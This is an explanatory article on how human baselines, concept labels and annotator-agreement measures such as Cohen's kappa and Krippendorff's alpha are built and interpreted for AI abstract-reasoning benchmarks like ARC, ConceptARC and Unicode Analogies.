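# Human baselines in AI abstract-reasoning benchmarks: concept labels, annotator agreement and the human–model gap

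## Abstract-reasoning tests and why people are scored on them

An abstract-reasoning test is a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Psychologists began using such puzzles in the 1930s to measure human intelligence. AI researchers later adopted them, largely because they require so little background knowledge that a designer can list it all in advance, which nobody can do for a test built on newspaper articles or photographs. A fixed collection of puzzles with agreed scoring is called a benchmark, and its designers usually test people on it as well as AI systems. A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without human scores, because it is good if most people score 40% but poor if most score 95%.

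### The puzzles

Progressive matrices are the oldest format still in common use. The psychologist John C. Raven published the first set in 1938. The solver sees a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing and picks it from a short list of candidates, often eight. If the top row shows one, two and three circles, the middle row one, two and three squares, and the bottom row one triangle, two triangles and a blank, the missing figure is three triangles. In harder matrices, number, size and shading all change at once.

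Bongard problems are named after Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist who published a hundred of them in 1967. Each has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state the rule that separates them. If every left-hand picture has a dot inside a closed curve and every right-hand picture has a dot outside one, the solution is "inside versus outside". Lucky guesses are rare because there is no list of answers to choose from, but marking is harder because someone has to decide whether a differently worded answer states the same rule.

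Most of the recent argument about how people and models compare at abstract reasoning concerns the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, released in 2019. Each puzzle, which Chollet called a task, starts with a few demonstrations, usually around three according to *ARC-AGI-1*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark. Each demonstration pairs an input grid with an output grid. The solver then gets a test input grid and has to produce its output. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours.

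*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small task in this format. Each input is a row of coloured cells, and each output is one cell in the colour of the middle cell. Given red, blue and green, the solver should return a single blue cell. In another example, the solver deletes only the topmost and bottommost objects. The output has to match the designer's grid exactly, including its size, so one wrong cell fails the task.

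To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge that people are born with or learn very early: that the world divides into objects, how to count and compare small quantities, and basic geometry such as symmetry and containment. If he succeeded, people should do well on the puzzles without training, which researchers can test.

ARC is now called ARC-AGI-1. Its 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, keeps the grids but has harder tasks. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. At each step the player receives a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). For example, a player might find that one action moves a small square upwards, then that touching a yellow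 patch opens a gap in a wall, and learn the goal only when passing through the gap ends the level. Unlike in the earlier versions, the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

ConceptARC, an offshoot of ARC, is important for interpreting people's scores. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) raised two objections to the original corpus. Many of its tasks are hard even for people, so a machine could make real progress without a visible change in its score. And solving a single counting puzzle is weak evidence that the solver can count, because some other trick may have worked on that puzzle. ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "order" and "extend to boundary", with ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task. That makes 30 test inputs per concept and 480 in all.

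The ten tasks for a concept look quite different from one another. For sameness, one task requires the solver to keep only the objects that share a shape, and another to keep the lines that share an orientation. In a third, a grey line splits the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. Moskvichev and colleagues assumed that a solver who solves most of a concept's tasks probably has the concept, and that a solver who solves one and fails the rest probably found a shortcut.

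### From puzzles to scores

An item is one puzzle or question that receives its own mark. In ConceptARC, each item is one test input together with its demonstrations, so there are 480 items. Beger and colleagues, who reused the benchmark, call each of these a task and so count 30 tasks per concept. The organisers of the 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle, a website for programming contests, counted a task as solved only if the program got all of its test inputs right. Nearly all the public ARC tasks have just one test input, so marking by task or by test input gives similar results there. The results would differ more on ConceptARC, where each task has three test inputs. A solver that gets 80% of test inputs right, with its errors scattered at random, would get all three right in only about 51% of tasks.

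The answer key is the set of responses that count as correct. For ARC and ConceptARC, it contains one output grid per test input but does not state a rule. The designer had a rule in mind (the intended rule), but a solver who reaches the right grid another way still gets full marks.

Chance level is the score that guessing alone would produce. In a matrix problem with eight candidates, it is one in eight, or 12.5%. When the solver has to draw the output, it is usually close to zero, because even a three-by-three grid in ten colours allows a billion different outputs. Guessing is more likely to succeed when the puzzle is small and the solver understands part of the rule. In the middle-colour puzzle with a row of five different colours, a solver who has noticed only that the output is one cell copied from the row has a one-in-five chance of being right with one guess, and a three-in-five chance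 with three different guesses. Moskvichev and colleagues allowed people and programs three guesses per test input, so a solver who only half understood the rule could still have a good chance of being right on the smallest puzzles.

A human baseline is the score that people get under a stated procedure, for comparison with models. The procedure is part of the definition because the score depends on it. For ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues calculated the fraction of participants who solved each item, then averaged those fractions across items. The result is a group average that may not match any one participant's score, whereas a model's score on the same items measures a single solver.

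The human–model gap is the human baseline minus the model's score. In Moskvichev and colleagues' study, people averaged 91% on the concept "inside and outside". The program that had won the Kaggle competition scored 57% and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored 10%, so the gaps were 34 and 81 percentage points. A negative gap means that the model did better than the people. The gap is only meaningful if the people and the model were tested on the same items, and in published comparisons they often weren't.

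### Two uses for a human score

Researchers test people on these puzzles for two quite different reasons.

One reason to test people is to show that the items are solvable. A puzzle's designer already knows the intended rule, so they can't easily judge whether anyone else could find it. If no one can, a model's failure on that item is uninformative, because the demonstrations may be ambiguous or the answer key wrong. One person solving an item is nearly enough to show that it is solvable. The human study for ARC-AGI-2 was run for this purpose and showed that people with no prior training could solve every task in the benchmark.

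The other reason to score people is to set a bar that a model must reach to count as "human-level". Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation used a human score this way when he said that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was "effectively reaching human parity" on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the remark. The comparison behind it was that the model had used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

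Setting a human baseline for AI models to meet requires deciding which people to include, how many attempts they get, and whether the average, median or best score represents the group. These choices matter little when the only question is whether a puzzle can be solved.

Problems arise when a score collected for the first purpose is used for the second. For example, IntuitionLabs listed systems on its company blog with scores as high as 97.9% on ARC-AGI-2, then concluded that all of them still fell short of human-level general intelligence, adding that "humans solve 100%" of the tasks. Humans do collectively solve all the tasks, but it does not follow that any one human does.

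A toy example shows how large the mistake can be. Ten people each attempt the same ten items. Each person solves six items, and each item is solved by six people. Because someone solved every item, "humans" collectively score 100%, but the average and best individual scores are both 60%. A model that scores 75% therefore beats all ten people but is 25 points below the collective score.

Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1, with real money attached. ARC Prize describes its tasks as "trivial for humans". The 2024 competition offered $600,000 to any program that exceeded 85% on a private set of 100 tasks. Yet the average human score, which Beger and colleagues cite from an earlier study, was 64%, and that was on a public set they describe as somewhat easier. In December 2024 an experimental OpenAI model, o3-preview, scored 75% with a low computing budget. Was that human-level? It was well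 above the average person and below the prize threshold, and nowhere near what one would expect of a solver for whom the tasks were trivial. (With more computing power the model reached 87%, which cleared the threshold too, though it was not eligible for the prize.)

A human baseline can also be too low if it averages the scores of inattentive or poorly instructed participants. A model can then be called human-level even though people who were trying would outscore it. "Human-level" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which human score the model was compared with.

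### Where models stand

By late 2026, the best models scored far above average human scores on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% each. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an ARC Prize statement that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Small competition systems score almost as high. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning entry of 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, compared with 24.03% for the winner a year earlier.

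For most of the history of these benchmarks, people scored far higher than machines, and researchers wanted to know why. The winner of the 2020 Kaggle competition solved 21% of the hidden ARC tasks, and as late as April 2023 the best known result, from combining the top two programs, was about 31%. A rough human baseline was good enough then, because a program that scores 21% is far below people whether they average 64% or 80%. A program that scores 75% would be above the first average but below the second, so comparing it with people requires a more precise baseline.

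The question is therefore now both why models trail people and what it shows when a model passes them. The second question came up with matrix puzzles before it did with ARC. By the time Moskvichev and colleagues wrote, deep learning systems had overtaken human accuracy on automatically generated matrix problems. But when their group tested some of those systems on systematic variations of the same concepts, it found that the systems had not learned the concepts in a way that carried over to the variations.

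### Where people come into a benchmark

People enter the making of such a benchmark at three points, and only the last of them shows up in the published human score.

First, an annotator gives each image or item a concept label, a tag that records which idea it expresses. Moskvichev and colleagues chose their 16 concepts first and then built every task by hand, relying on their own intuitions about the concepts people use. In other benchmarks, annotators have to decide what existing images express, which leaves more room for one person's idiosyncrasies. A wrong label can distort the breakdown by concept without changing the total score, for example when a failure at counting is recorded as a failure at symmetry.

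The labels also need to be checked, usually by having a second annotator label the same material without seeing the first one's choices and then comparing the two sets. If two careful people often disagree about whether a picture shows "closure", it is unclear what a model has got wrong when its answer matches one of theirs.

The people who take the test are called participants. ConceptARC had 415 of them after exclusions, recruited through the online platforms Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that a participant could always finish faster by pretending to fail a puzzle than by trying to solve it. Each person who did this and got past the checks would have lowered the human baseline and narrowed the human–model gap without any change in the models.

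## Concept labels that annotators invent as they go

An annotator who labels images for a benchmark can choose concept labels from a list written beforehand or invent them while looking at the images. For ConceptARC, Moskvichev and colleagues fixed a list of 16 concepts and then drew puzzles to fit them. Unicode Analogies, a set of matrix puzzles whose pictures are characters from the world's writing systems, started from the pictures instead. One author looked at existing characters, decided what each could be seen as showing, and labelled them accordingly. Software then used those labels to decide which answer to each puzzle was right, so anything he overlooked could cause an error in the answer key.

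### Open coding and fixed lists

Social scientists call such a label a code, and inventing codes while reading is called open coding. It is part of grounded theory, a method that sociologists introduced in 1967 for building a theory from interviews and observations rather than testing one chosen in advance. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, give the example of a patient who spreads activities over the morning and rests between shaving and bathing. A researcher might label this "pacing". The researcher then compares each new incident with the first and gives it the same label if the two seem alike. Later, the researcher groups related labels into a broader category. For example, "pacing", "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet" are all things people do to control an illness.

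Every label is provisional at first, and the researcher should drop it if it doesn't keep turning up in the data, even if they are attached to it. Corbin and Strauss expect constant comparison to expose mistakes, because an incident under the wrong label will eventually look out of place beside the others. They also advise researchers to try out their concepts on colleagues to guard against bias.

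The psychologist Philipp Mayring developed a more rule-bound procedure around 1980, for a study of unemployment that had produced about 600 interviews and more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Mayring (2000) calls it inductive category development in *Qualitative Content Analysis*. The researcher uses the theory and the research question to define which aspects of the material are relevant, writes down tentative categories while working through the text, then revises them and merges them into a few main ones. A reliability check tests whether different coders apply the categories in the same way, though Mayring accepts a lower level of agreement than quantitative researchers usually demand and uses only trained members of the project team as coders.

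When coders make up their own labels, they can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. If they label from a fixed list, a disagreement means that someone has misread the passage or the rule, or that the rule is too vague and needs rewriting. In Mayring's example of a fixed list, coders sort interview passages by how much self-confidence the speaker shows. Each level comes with a definition, sample quotations and a rule. A passage counts as "high" only if all three aspects of the definition point that way, and otherwise the coder has to consider "middle".

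### Several defensible sets of codes

Experienced researchers can label the same sentence very differently. Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025), in *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, asked three experienced qualitative researchers to write a code for each of 15 sentences. In one sentence, somebody says they can ask their voice assistant about the weather. An earlier group of coders had discussed this sentence and settled on "weather". The three experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command".

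All four labels are true of the sentence. "Weather" is the most useful for studying what people ask their assistants, and "voice command" might be better for studying how people operate them. Parfenova and colleagues thought that the experts had overcomplicated a simple sentence, and one of the coders admitted that they tended to over-interpret. But when the experts rated everyone's labels for all the sentences, they consistently rated one coder's labels higher than the agreed labels, even though that coder had strayed further from the agreed labels. Agreement among coders was poor, at 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

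Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, argue that low agreement is no failure at this stage. The purpose of open coding is to notice as much as possible in the material. If an expert's list serves as the answer key, a coder who notices something that the expert missed loses marks for it. (Researchers dispute whether agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa suit open codes at all.)

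Some codes are still better than others. For example, "inside and outside" is a wrong label for a picture of three separate dots. Corbin and Strauss say that a second investigator with the same theoretical perspective, following the same general rules under similar conditions, should arrive at the same general scheme, and that the two should be able to settle their differences by going back to the data.

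A sociologist can accept several defensible codings because the codes help develop a theory, which still has to be argued for. Several defensible codings are a bigger problem in a multiple-choice puzzle, where exactly one candidate has to be right. Software that builds puzzles from codes also has to assume that a concept is absent from a picture if annotators didn't label it, which open coding isn't designed to establish.

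### How Unicode Analogies was built

Spratley, Ehinger and Miller deliberately chose ambiguous pictures for *Unicode Analogies*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They object to what they call objectivism, the assumption that a scene contains a definite number of things and that each belongs to a single class. A child may see a tree stump surrounded by mushrooms as a dining table for small creatures without being wrong. In earlier computer-generated matrix puzzles, a program could identify the triangles and circles first and then work out the rule. Spratley and colleagues wanted puzzles in which the solver can't tell which feature of a picture is important without looking at the other pictures.

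The first author began by drawing up the scheme of concepts. He took familiar ones, such as size and shape, from older matrix puzzles and Bongard problems, then added others through open coding as he studied hundreds of characters from Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts. The group describes his method as resembling Mayring's inductive category development. The concepts range from features of the whole picture, such as the amount of ink, through local features, such as the number of dashes, to relations between parts.

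He then preselected 4,000 characters that were simple and abstract enough and had suitable fonts. To label them, he went through the scheme one concept at a time and picked the characters in which he readily saw that concept. Just over 2,500 characters received labels, averaging 2.8 each, and the most ambiguous character had 20. Nobody else selected or labelled the characters, so there was no second coder for the reliability check that Mayring's procedure calls for.

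Spratley and colleagues say that checking every image for every feature would have taken orders of magnitude more annotation than going concept by concept. But when a label is missing, the software can't distinguish between a character that lacks the feature and one where the annotator didn't pick it out, perhaps because he was tired or saw something else in the character first.

The software assembled each puzzle as two rows of three characters, with the last character of the second row missing. It picked a concept and one of five rules. The concept's value could stay constant along the row, rise or fall, follow simple arithmetic, or take the same three values in both rows, or the third character could combine what the first two show separately. For example, to make the number of dots fall, the software might look up characters with three dots, two dots and one dot. The solver had to choose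 the missing character from four candidates.

The other three candidates are foils, or deliberately wrong answers. Each foil has a label under the same general concept as the right answer. If the rule is about dots, for example, all four candidates have dots, so a solver can't find the answer by picking the only one with dots. The software rejected any foil whose labels would complete the rule or some other rule, though it could rule out other rules only "as far as the system can infer from character annotations". Spratley and colleagues say they can't guarantee that every puzzle has exactly one right answer or that people will find it intuitive. They defend the collection as a whole because people could largely solve it, although their participants averaged only 55.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

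### From a missing label to a faulty item

Suppose a row calls for a three-sided shape. The annotator labelled one foil "four-sided" because it contains a square, but missed a small triangle in it, so the item has two right answers. A solver who spots the triangle and picks that foil gets no credit, and the published score counts the answer as a failure to understand shapes.

A short calculation shows how quickly such omissions add up. Let *q* be the probability that a foil has the decisive feature without the label for it. A single foil is sound with probability 1 − *q*. If omissions are independent of one another, all three foils are sound with probability (1 − *q*)³, so the probability that at least one foil is a second right answer is

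1 − (1 − *q*)³.

The values of *q* in the table are illustrative assumptions, not measurements of Unicode Analogies. The last column shows the expected score of an ideal solver who sees every right answer in a puzzle and picks one at random.

| Chance that a foil has the unlabelled feature (*q*) | Puzzles with a second right answer | Expected score of the ideal solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 97% |
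| 5% | 14% | 93% |
| 10% | 27% | 86% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% |

Even a careful annotator who catches 90% of such features would leave more than a quarter of the puzzles faulty. But omissions at that rate would lower the ideal solver's score by only 14 points, so they couldn't by themselves explain why real participants lost 44.5.

The damage would be greater near the top of the scale. With *q* at 10%, a model that scored 95% would be beating the ideal solver, which it could do only by preferring the annotator's answer to others that were equally right. This is plausible because Spratley and colleagues trained their models on thousands of puzzles built from the same person's labels. That gives a model plenty of opportunity to learn what he tends to notice, while a participant who has seen a few solved examples has almost none.

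Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because people overlook some kinds of feature more than others. Suppose the annotator never missed a label for half of the concepts and missed 20% for the other half. The average *q* is still 10%, and the share of faulty puzzles falls slightly, to 24%. But all the faulty puzzles belong to the second half of the concepts, where 49% of puzzles are faulty. Anyone comparing scores by concept would conclude that solvers are bad at the concepts the annotator often failed to label.

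A puzzle can also go wrong because the annotator never thought of a relevant concept. All five of its pictures might happen to lean to the right, along with one of the foils, and a solver could reasonably choose that foil. If the scheme has no concept for leaning, the software can't detect this alternative rule, however thoroughly the annotator applied the other concepts.

*GlyphPattern* (Wu, Kim and Anderson, 2024) is also a benchmark made from written characters, but it involved many more people and a check on the wrong answers. The labels came from an online game in which each player chose some characters from an unfamiliar script and wrote a rule that separated them from the rest, such as symmetry around a vertical axis. At least three minutes later, the player had to pick out the same characters again using only the written rule. Five researchers then independently validated the rules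 and removed redundant ones, which left 318 rules from 40 writing systems. In the benchmark, the solver sees the two groups of characters and chooses the correct rule from four. Wu and colleagues drew the three wrong rules at random, checked by hand whether any of them also fitted, and replaced those that did.

Checking by hand directly addresses the problem of a second right answer. The game's own test is weaker than it may look, because a player who can reapply their own rule has shown that the rule is usable but not that a stranger would come up with it. Wu and colleagues contrast their patterns, which they say people solve easily, with the 55% solve rate on Unicode Analogies. But the tasks differ, and recognising a correct description is easier than finding an unstated rule.

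Unicode Analogies was too big for the same treatment. A single version had 8,000 to 10,000 puzzles, with up to 30,000 foils, and the group generated many versions. Somebody could still have checked the puzzles that people saw, because 30 participants attempted 15 each, which makes at most 450.

### Checking labels without an answer key

If there is no correct set of codes, a researcher can still compare several coders' sets with one another. Chen and colleagues do this by first merging the sets. A program combines codes that mean nearly the same thing, such as "User Feedback" and "Feedback from User", and the merged list stands in for everything that a reasonable reader might notice in the material. They then calculate four figures for each coder:

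- Coverage is the share of the merged list that the coder found, with more weight on codes that several coders found.
- Overlap is a similar share, calculated after removing the coder's own contribution from the list, so that it reflects only what the others noticed.
- Novelty measures how much the coder found that nobody else did.
- Divergence measures how differently the coder's codes are spread over the list compared with the other coders' codes.

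To test whether these measures can detect bad coding, Chen and colleagues had four people and four differently prompted versions of a language model code 127 messages from an online community of teachers and software designers. They then replaced one of the machine coders with deliberately poor ones. A coder that read an unrelated conversation was easy to detect. Its coverage was 35.6%, its overlap with the others was 15.6%, and its divergence was 75.7%, compared with 64.9% for the normal version. A coder told to produce far too many codes was harder to detect. Its coverage, overlap and novelty all rose and its divergence hardly changed, so it would have seemed excellent if judged by coverage alone.

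These measures could have shown whether other people looking at Unicode characters come up with a similar scheme, but they need at least two coders. With only one, the merged list is that coder's own list, so coverage is always 100%. The measures also compare lists of ideas and don't check whether each picture has all the labels it should. An annotator whose scheme includes "closure" gets full credit for it even after missing it in a tenth of the characters, and such omissions produce faulty foils.

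A simpler test is to ask people whether the labels fit, and to include some wrong labels to check that they aren't agreeing with everything. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, did this for a collection of icons. They wanted to know how image-recognition models get from visible things, such as a flame and a frowning face, to an abstract idea such as "angry". The abstract labels were the words under which the group had collected the icons from an online library, and the words for visible things came from a small language model, GPT-5-nano, so nobody had open-coded the icons.

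Three annotators rated how well each of 100 icons matched its real label and a random one. On a scale from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (strongly related), the real labels averaged 3.86 and the random ones 1.85. The annotators also marked which of ten things supposedly visible in each icon they couldn't see. On average, they marked 0.68 of the ten real words for these things and 8.36 of the ten random ones.

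So the labels do describe the icons, but comparing them with random labels is a weak test, because most of the collection's 1,355 abstract concepts have nothing to do with any given icon. "Furious" would outscore a random word by almost as much as "angry" does, so the test can't show that a label is the best one available. The average rating of 3.86 is also slightly below "moderately related", which Ding and colleagues attribute to concepts that are inherently ambiguous. A more serious problem for building puzzles is that the annotators marked listed words that didn't appear in the picture, but nobody asked them to name visible things the list had missed.

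Ding and colleagues' labelling method partly fills this gap. After collecting a vocabulary for each concept, they had the language model decide whether each word applied to each icon. This exhaustive check was impractical for a single human annotator in Unicode Analogies. A model will also miss some labels, and people would have to audit a sample of its "no" answers, but a missing label would at least mean that the model had checked for the feature.

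### Recognising a label and inventing one

The most thorough check of concept labels on grid puzzles comes from an enlarged ConceptARC. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for the original 16 concepts, and released 1,600 of them, 100 per concept, as ConceptARC-100. The program combines a layout (what is on the grid), a selector (which objects to change) and an action (what to do to them). For "inside and outside", it might draw a hollow rectangle with small markers in and around it, select the markers inside and turn them green. The concept restricts which combinations the program may use, so each task has a label before the program draws its grids.

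The tasks came from code that applies its rule mechanically, and the group looked at every task during generation. A research assistant then checked the whole set. A task passed if its rule held in all the examples and a solver could work out the rule unambiguously from the three demonstrations. Despite the group's earlier inspection, the assistant rejected 6.2% of the tasks, or about 100. The group corrected them, and a second audit of all 1,600 found four more, which they revised.

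The assistant also had to choose which of the 16 concepts each task expressed, or "Other", without seeing the intended label. The choice matched the intended concept in 96.75% of cases, compared with about 6% expected from random guessing. Most of the mismatches involved "complete shape", for which the assistant chose "Other" in 8% of tasks.

That figure is impressive, but it measures recognition, which is much easier than invention. Annotators with a list know which features to look for and how general the label should be, so they don't have to choose between "inside", "containment" and "spatial relation". They only need to pick the label that fits better than 15 others. Parfenova's experts had no list. If they had been given one that included "weather" but nothing about devices or commands, they would probably all have picked "weather" for the sentence about the voice assistant, and their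 agreement would have risen sharply without any change in how they understood the sentence.

The 96.75% therefore shows that a person can recognize the 16 concepts in the tasks once somebody has named them, but not that people would divide up the tasks that way on their own. Recognition may be enough for a benchmark that uses the labels as an answer key or to break down scores. To show that the labels are the concepts people naturally use, several people who had never seen the list would have to label the tasks with concepts of their own (open coding).

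Even with a list of concepts, a single label can omit part of what a task requires. A task that requires counting the objects inside a container could go under "count" or "inside and outside", and Mondorf and colleagues say that the label names only the main idea. When they searched for duplicates, they found five pairs of tasks that had the same rule under two different concepts, and they replaced those tasks. These were only ten of the 1,600 tasks, but in each pair the same puzzle would have counted as evidence about one concept or the other depending on how the generator had labelled it.

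### What a concept label leaves open

Two sets of puzzles can share a concept label but differ greatly in difficulty. Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available language model, scored 91% on "count" in the original ConceptARC and 33% in ConceptARC-100. On "same and different" it fell from 96% to 36%, and over all 16 concepts from 87% to 63%. Mondorf and colleagues can't rule out that the model had seen the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023. For counting, they also suggest that the difference may come from the answer format, because the original tasks usually require the count as a separate bar, whereas the new ones require it as coloured bars or stripes drawn over the input grid. Either way, each score measures how well the model handles one designer's way of turning counting into grids, rather than its ability to count.

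Mondorf and colleagues also examined whether models sort the tasks by concept internally. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, one for each layer, and similar lists suggest that the model treats two inputs as similar. The researchers recorded these lists after the model had processed a task's three demonstrations. They then compared a reference task with two others, one with the same label and one with a different label, and calculated how often the task with the same label was closer to the reference task. A label unrelated to the model's representations would give 50%.

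Qwen3.5-27B grouped tasks most clearly by the operation they require, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. At the layer where this grouping peaked, tasks with the same operation were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for tasks with the same concept. Tasks with similar operations might look alike, so the group repeated the comparison using only visually similar tasks, and the figure for operations fell only to 71.6%. The difference between operations and concepts was larger in a much smaller network that the group trained from scratch on the new tasks, at 86.2% for operations and 70.8% for concepts.

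The contrast is less clear than it looks from these figures, because the two ways of sorting overlap: half of the 16 concepts, including "copy" and "move to boundary", are themselves operations. The operation labels also come straight from the generator's code, and tasks with the same label share part of their program. Mondorf and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that the model uses the grouping when it solves a task. But 64.5% is well above chance, so the model also distinguishes the concepts to some extent. If operations affect how hard a task is for a model, it could score low on "inside and outside" because some tasks require a difficult operation, even if it can tell inside from outside. Researchers can check for this in ConceptARC-100 by comparing scores on tasks that share a concept but require different operations, since the generator records both for every task.

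## Measuring whether annotators agree

Benchmark designers who have labels from two annotators usually start with percentage agreement, which is how often the two gave the same label. This figure can mislead, because two people who ignore the pictures will still sometimes match by chance. Several coefficients correct for chance matches. Designers report them as evidence that labels don't depend on who assigned them, and some also use agreement between annotators as the "human" score that models have to beat.

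### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators look at the same 100 pictures and decide whether each one shows closure. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of pictures on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each had handed out the same number of labels at random. To find *p*ₑ, multiply the two annotators' shares of "closure" labels, do the same for "no closure", and add the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

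| | Both say "closure" | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Lopsided set | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

In the balanced set, each annotator chose "closure" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. The annotators exceeded chance by 40 percentage points out of a possible 50. In the lopsided set, each chose "closure" for 90 of the 100 pictures, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. They exceeded chance by 8 points out of a possible 18.

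The lower kappa reflects a real weakness, because when one annotator in the lopsided set says that a picture lacks closure, the other agrees only half the time, compared with 90% of the time in the balanced set. But kappa depends on the mix of pictures as well as on the annotators. Two people who each label 95% of pictures correctly, with independent errors, get a kappa of 0.81 if half the pictures show closure and 0.61 if nine in ten do.

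The usual verbal grades for kappa don't account for this. They come from a 1977 paper by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. On their scale, the two equally careful people above have "almost perfect" agreement on one set of pictures and barely "substantial" agreement on the other.

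A kappa is easier to interpret next to the percentage agreement, because the two together reveal how much agreement chance would have produced. Beger and colleagues reported both for four annotators who independently judged 192 puzzle rules written by people and models. Averaged over the six possible pairs of annotators, agreement was 84.8% and kappa was 0.70, which the group called substantial. Rearranging the formula gives

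*p*ₑ = (*p*ₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.848 − 0.70) / 0.30 ≈ 0.49.

The 49% figure for chance agreement is approximate, because an average of six kappas isn't the same as a kappa calculated from averages. If the annotators had used the three main classes equally, chance agreement would have been 33%. A figure of 49% means that one class dominated. For example, chance agreement would be 50% if two thirds of the rules were in one class and a sixth were in each of the others.

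Chance agreement matters much less when there are many labels and none dominates. The research assistant's 96.75% match with ConceptARC-100's 16 concept labels, for example, gives a kappa of about 0.97, almost the same as the raw percentage.

### More than two annotators

Cohen's kappa compares two people who have both labelled every item. With more annotators, a researcher can average it over all the pairs, as Beger and colleagues did, or use Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss' kappa starts from the share of annotator pairs that agree on each item. If two people label a picture "closure" and a third labels it "symmetry", one of the three pairs agrees. The average of these shares replaces *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ comes from how often the whole group used each label. Fleiss' kappa also allows different people to label different items, as long as every item gets the same number of labels.

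Krippendorff's alpha does not require that condition. It can also account for degrees of disagreement, which is useful when the labels are ratings. On a five-point scale, 4 against 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5, but an ordinary kappa counts them the same. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For simple categories, it is usually close to kappa. For the lopsided set above, alpha is 0.45.

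*Swiss4Arg* (2026) used alpha to measure agreement on a collection of Swiss voting brochures, in which annotators working in different national languages marked the parts of each argument and the relations between them. Agreement on the parts ranged from 0.23 to 0.86 between pairs of annotators and averaged 0.58. One annotator of the Romansh brochures agreed relatively poorly with people both inside and outside the Romansh team, which suggests that the cause was that person's way of labelling rather than the Romansh text. French and German annotators agreed with each other at 0.63 to 0.74, about as well as people working in the same language.

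### Three procedures called validation

When a paper describes its labels or results as "validated", the word can refer to any of three procedures. One is independent labelling by a second annotator, which all the coefficients above assume.

Having a reviewer accept or change each existing label takes less work than collecting independent labels. Beger and colleagues produced most of their labels this way and used independent annotators only for the sample of 192. Review can improve labels, but the reviewer's acceptance rate is a poor measure of agreement. Suppose the first annotator gets 80% of the labels right, and the reviewer notices half of the mistakes and never objects to a correct label. The reviewer accepts 90% of the labels. A reviewer who noticed no mistakes would accept 100%, so the acceptance rate rises as the checking gets worse.

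*K*-fold cross-validation tests a model rather than the labels. The researcher divides the labelled material into *k* equal parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. Wood, Rodeghero and colleagues (2018) used five parts in *Detecting Speech Act Types in Developer Question/Answer Conversations During Bug Repair*. They had applied 26 labels, such as "clarification question", to conversations in which programmers asked a supposed virtual assistant (in fact the researchers) for help. They then trained a program to predict the labels on the programmers' messages. On average, 69% of the labels it predicted were right, and it found 50% of those the researchers had assigned.

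Those percentages measure how well the program reproduced the researchers' labels, not whether the labels were good. If an annotator labels every ring with a gap "closure", a model can learn the mistake and score 100% in cross-validation. A low score doesn't show that the labels are bad either, because some may be too rare to learn, and Wood and colleagues had only eight examples of one label.

### The dispute over open codes

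Researchers disagree about whether kappa is the right check for labels that annotators invent as they go. Wood and colleagues describe the common view, which they trace to the computational linguist Jean Carletta. On this view, several annotators should label the material, and the researcher should accept the labels only if kappa exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the project needs more annotators.

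Wood and colleagues didn't follow this advice. To understand the conversations, an annotator had to know the software bugs that the programmers were fixing, and only two members of the team were both qualified and available. If the team had added less knowledgeable people, a majority of novices might have outvoted the experts. The two experts therefore labelled everything together and settled each disagreement by discussion as it arose. This produced only one set of labels, so agreement couldn't be calculated. The team accepted this because they cared more about getting the labels right.

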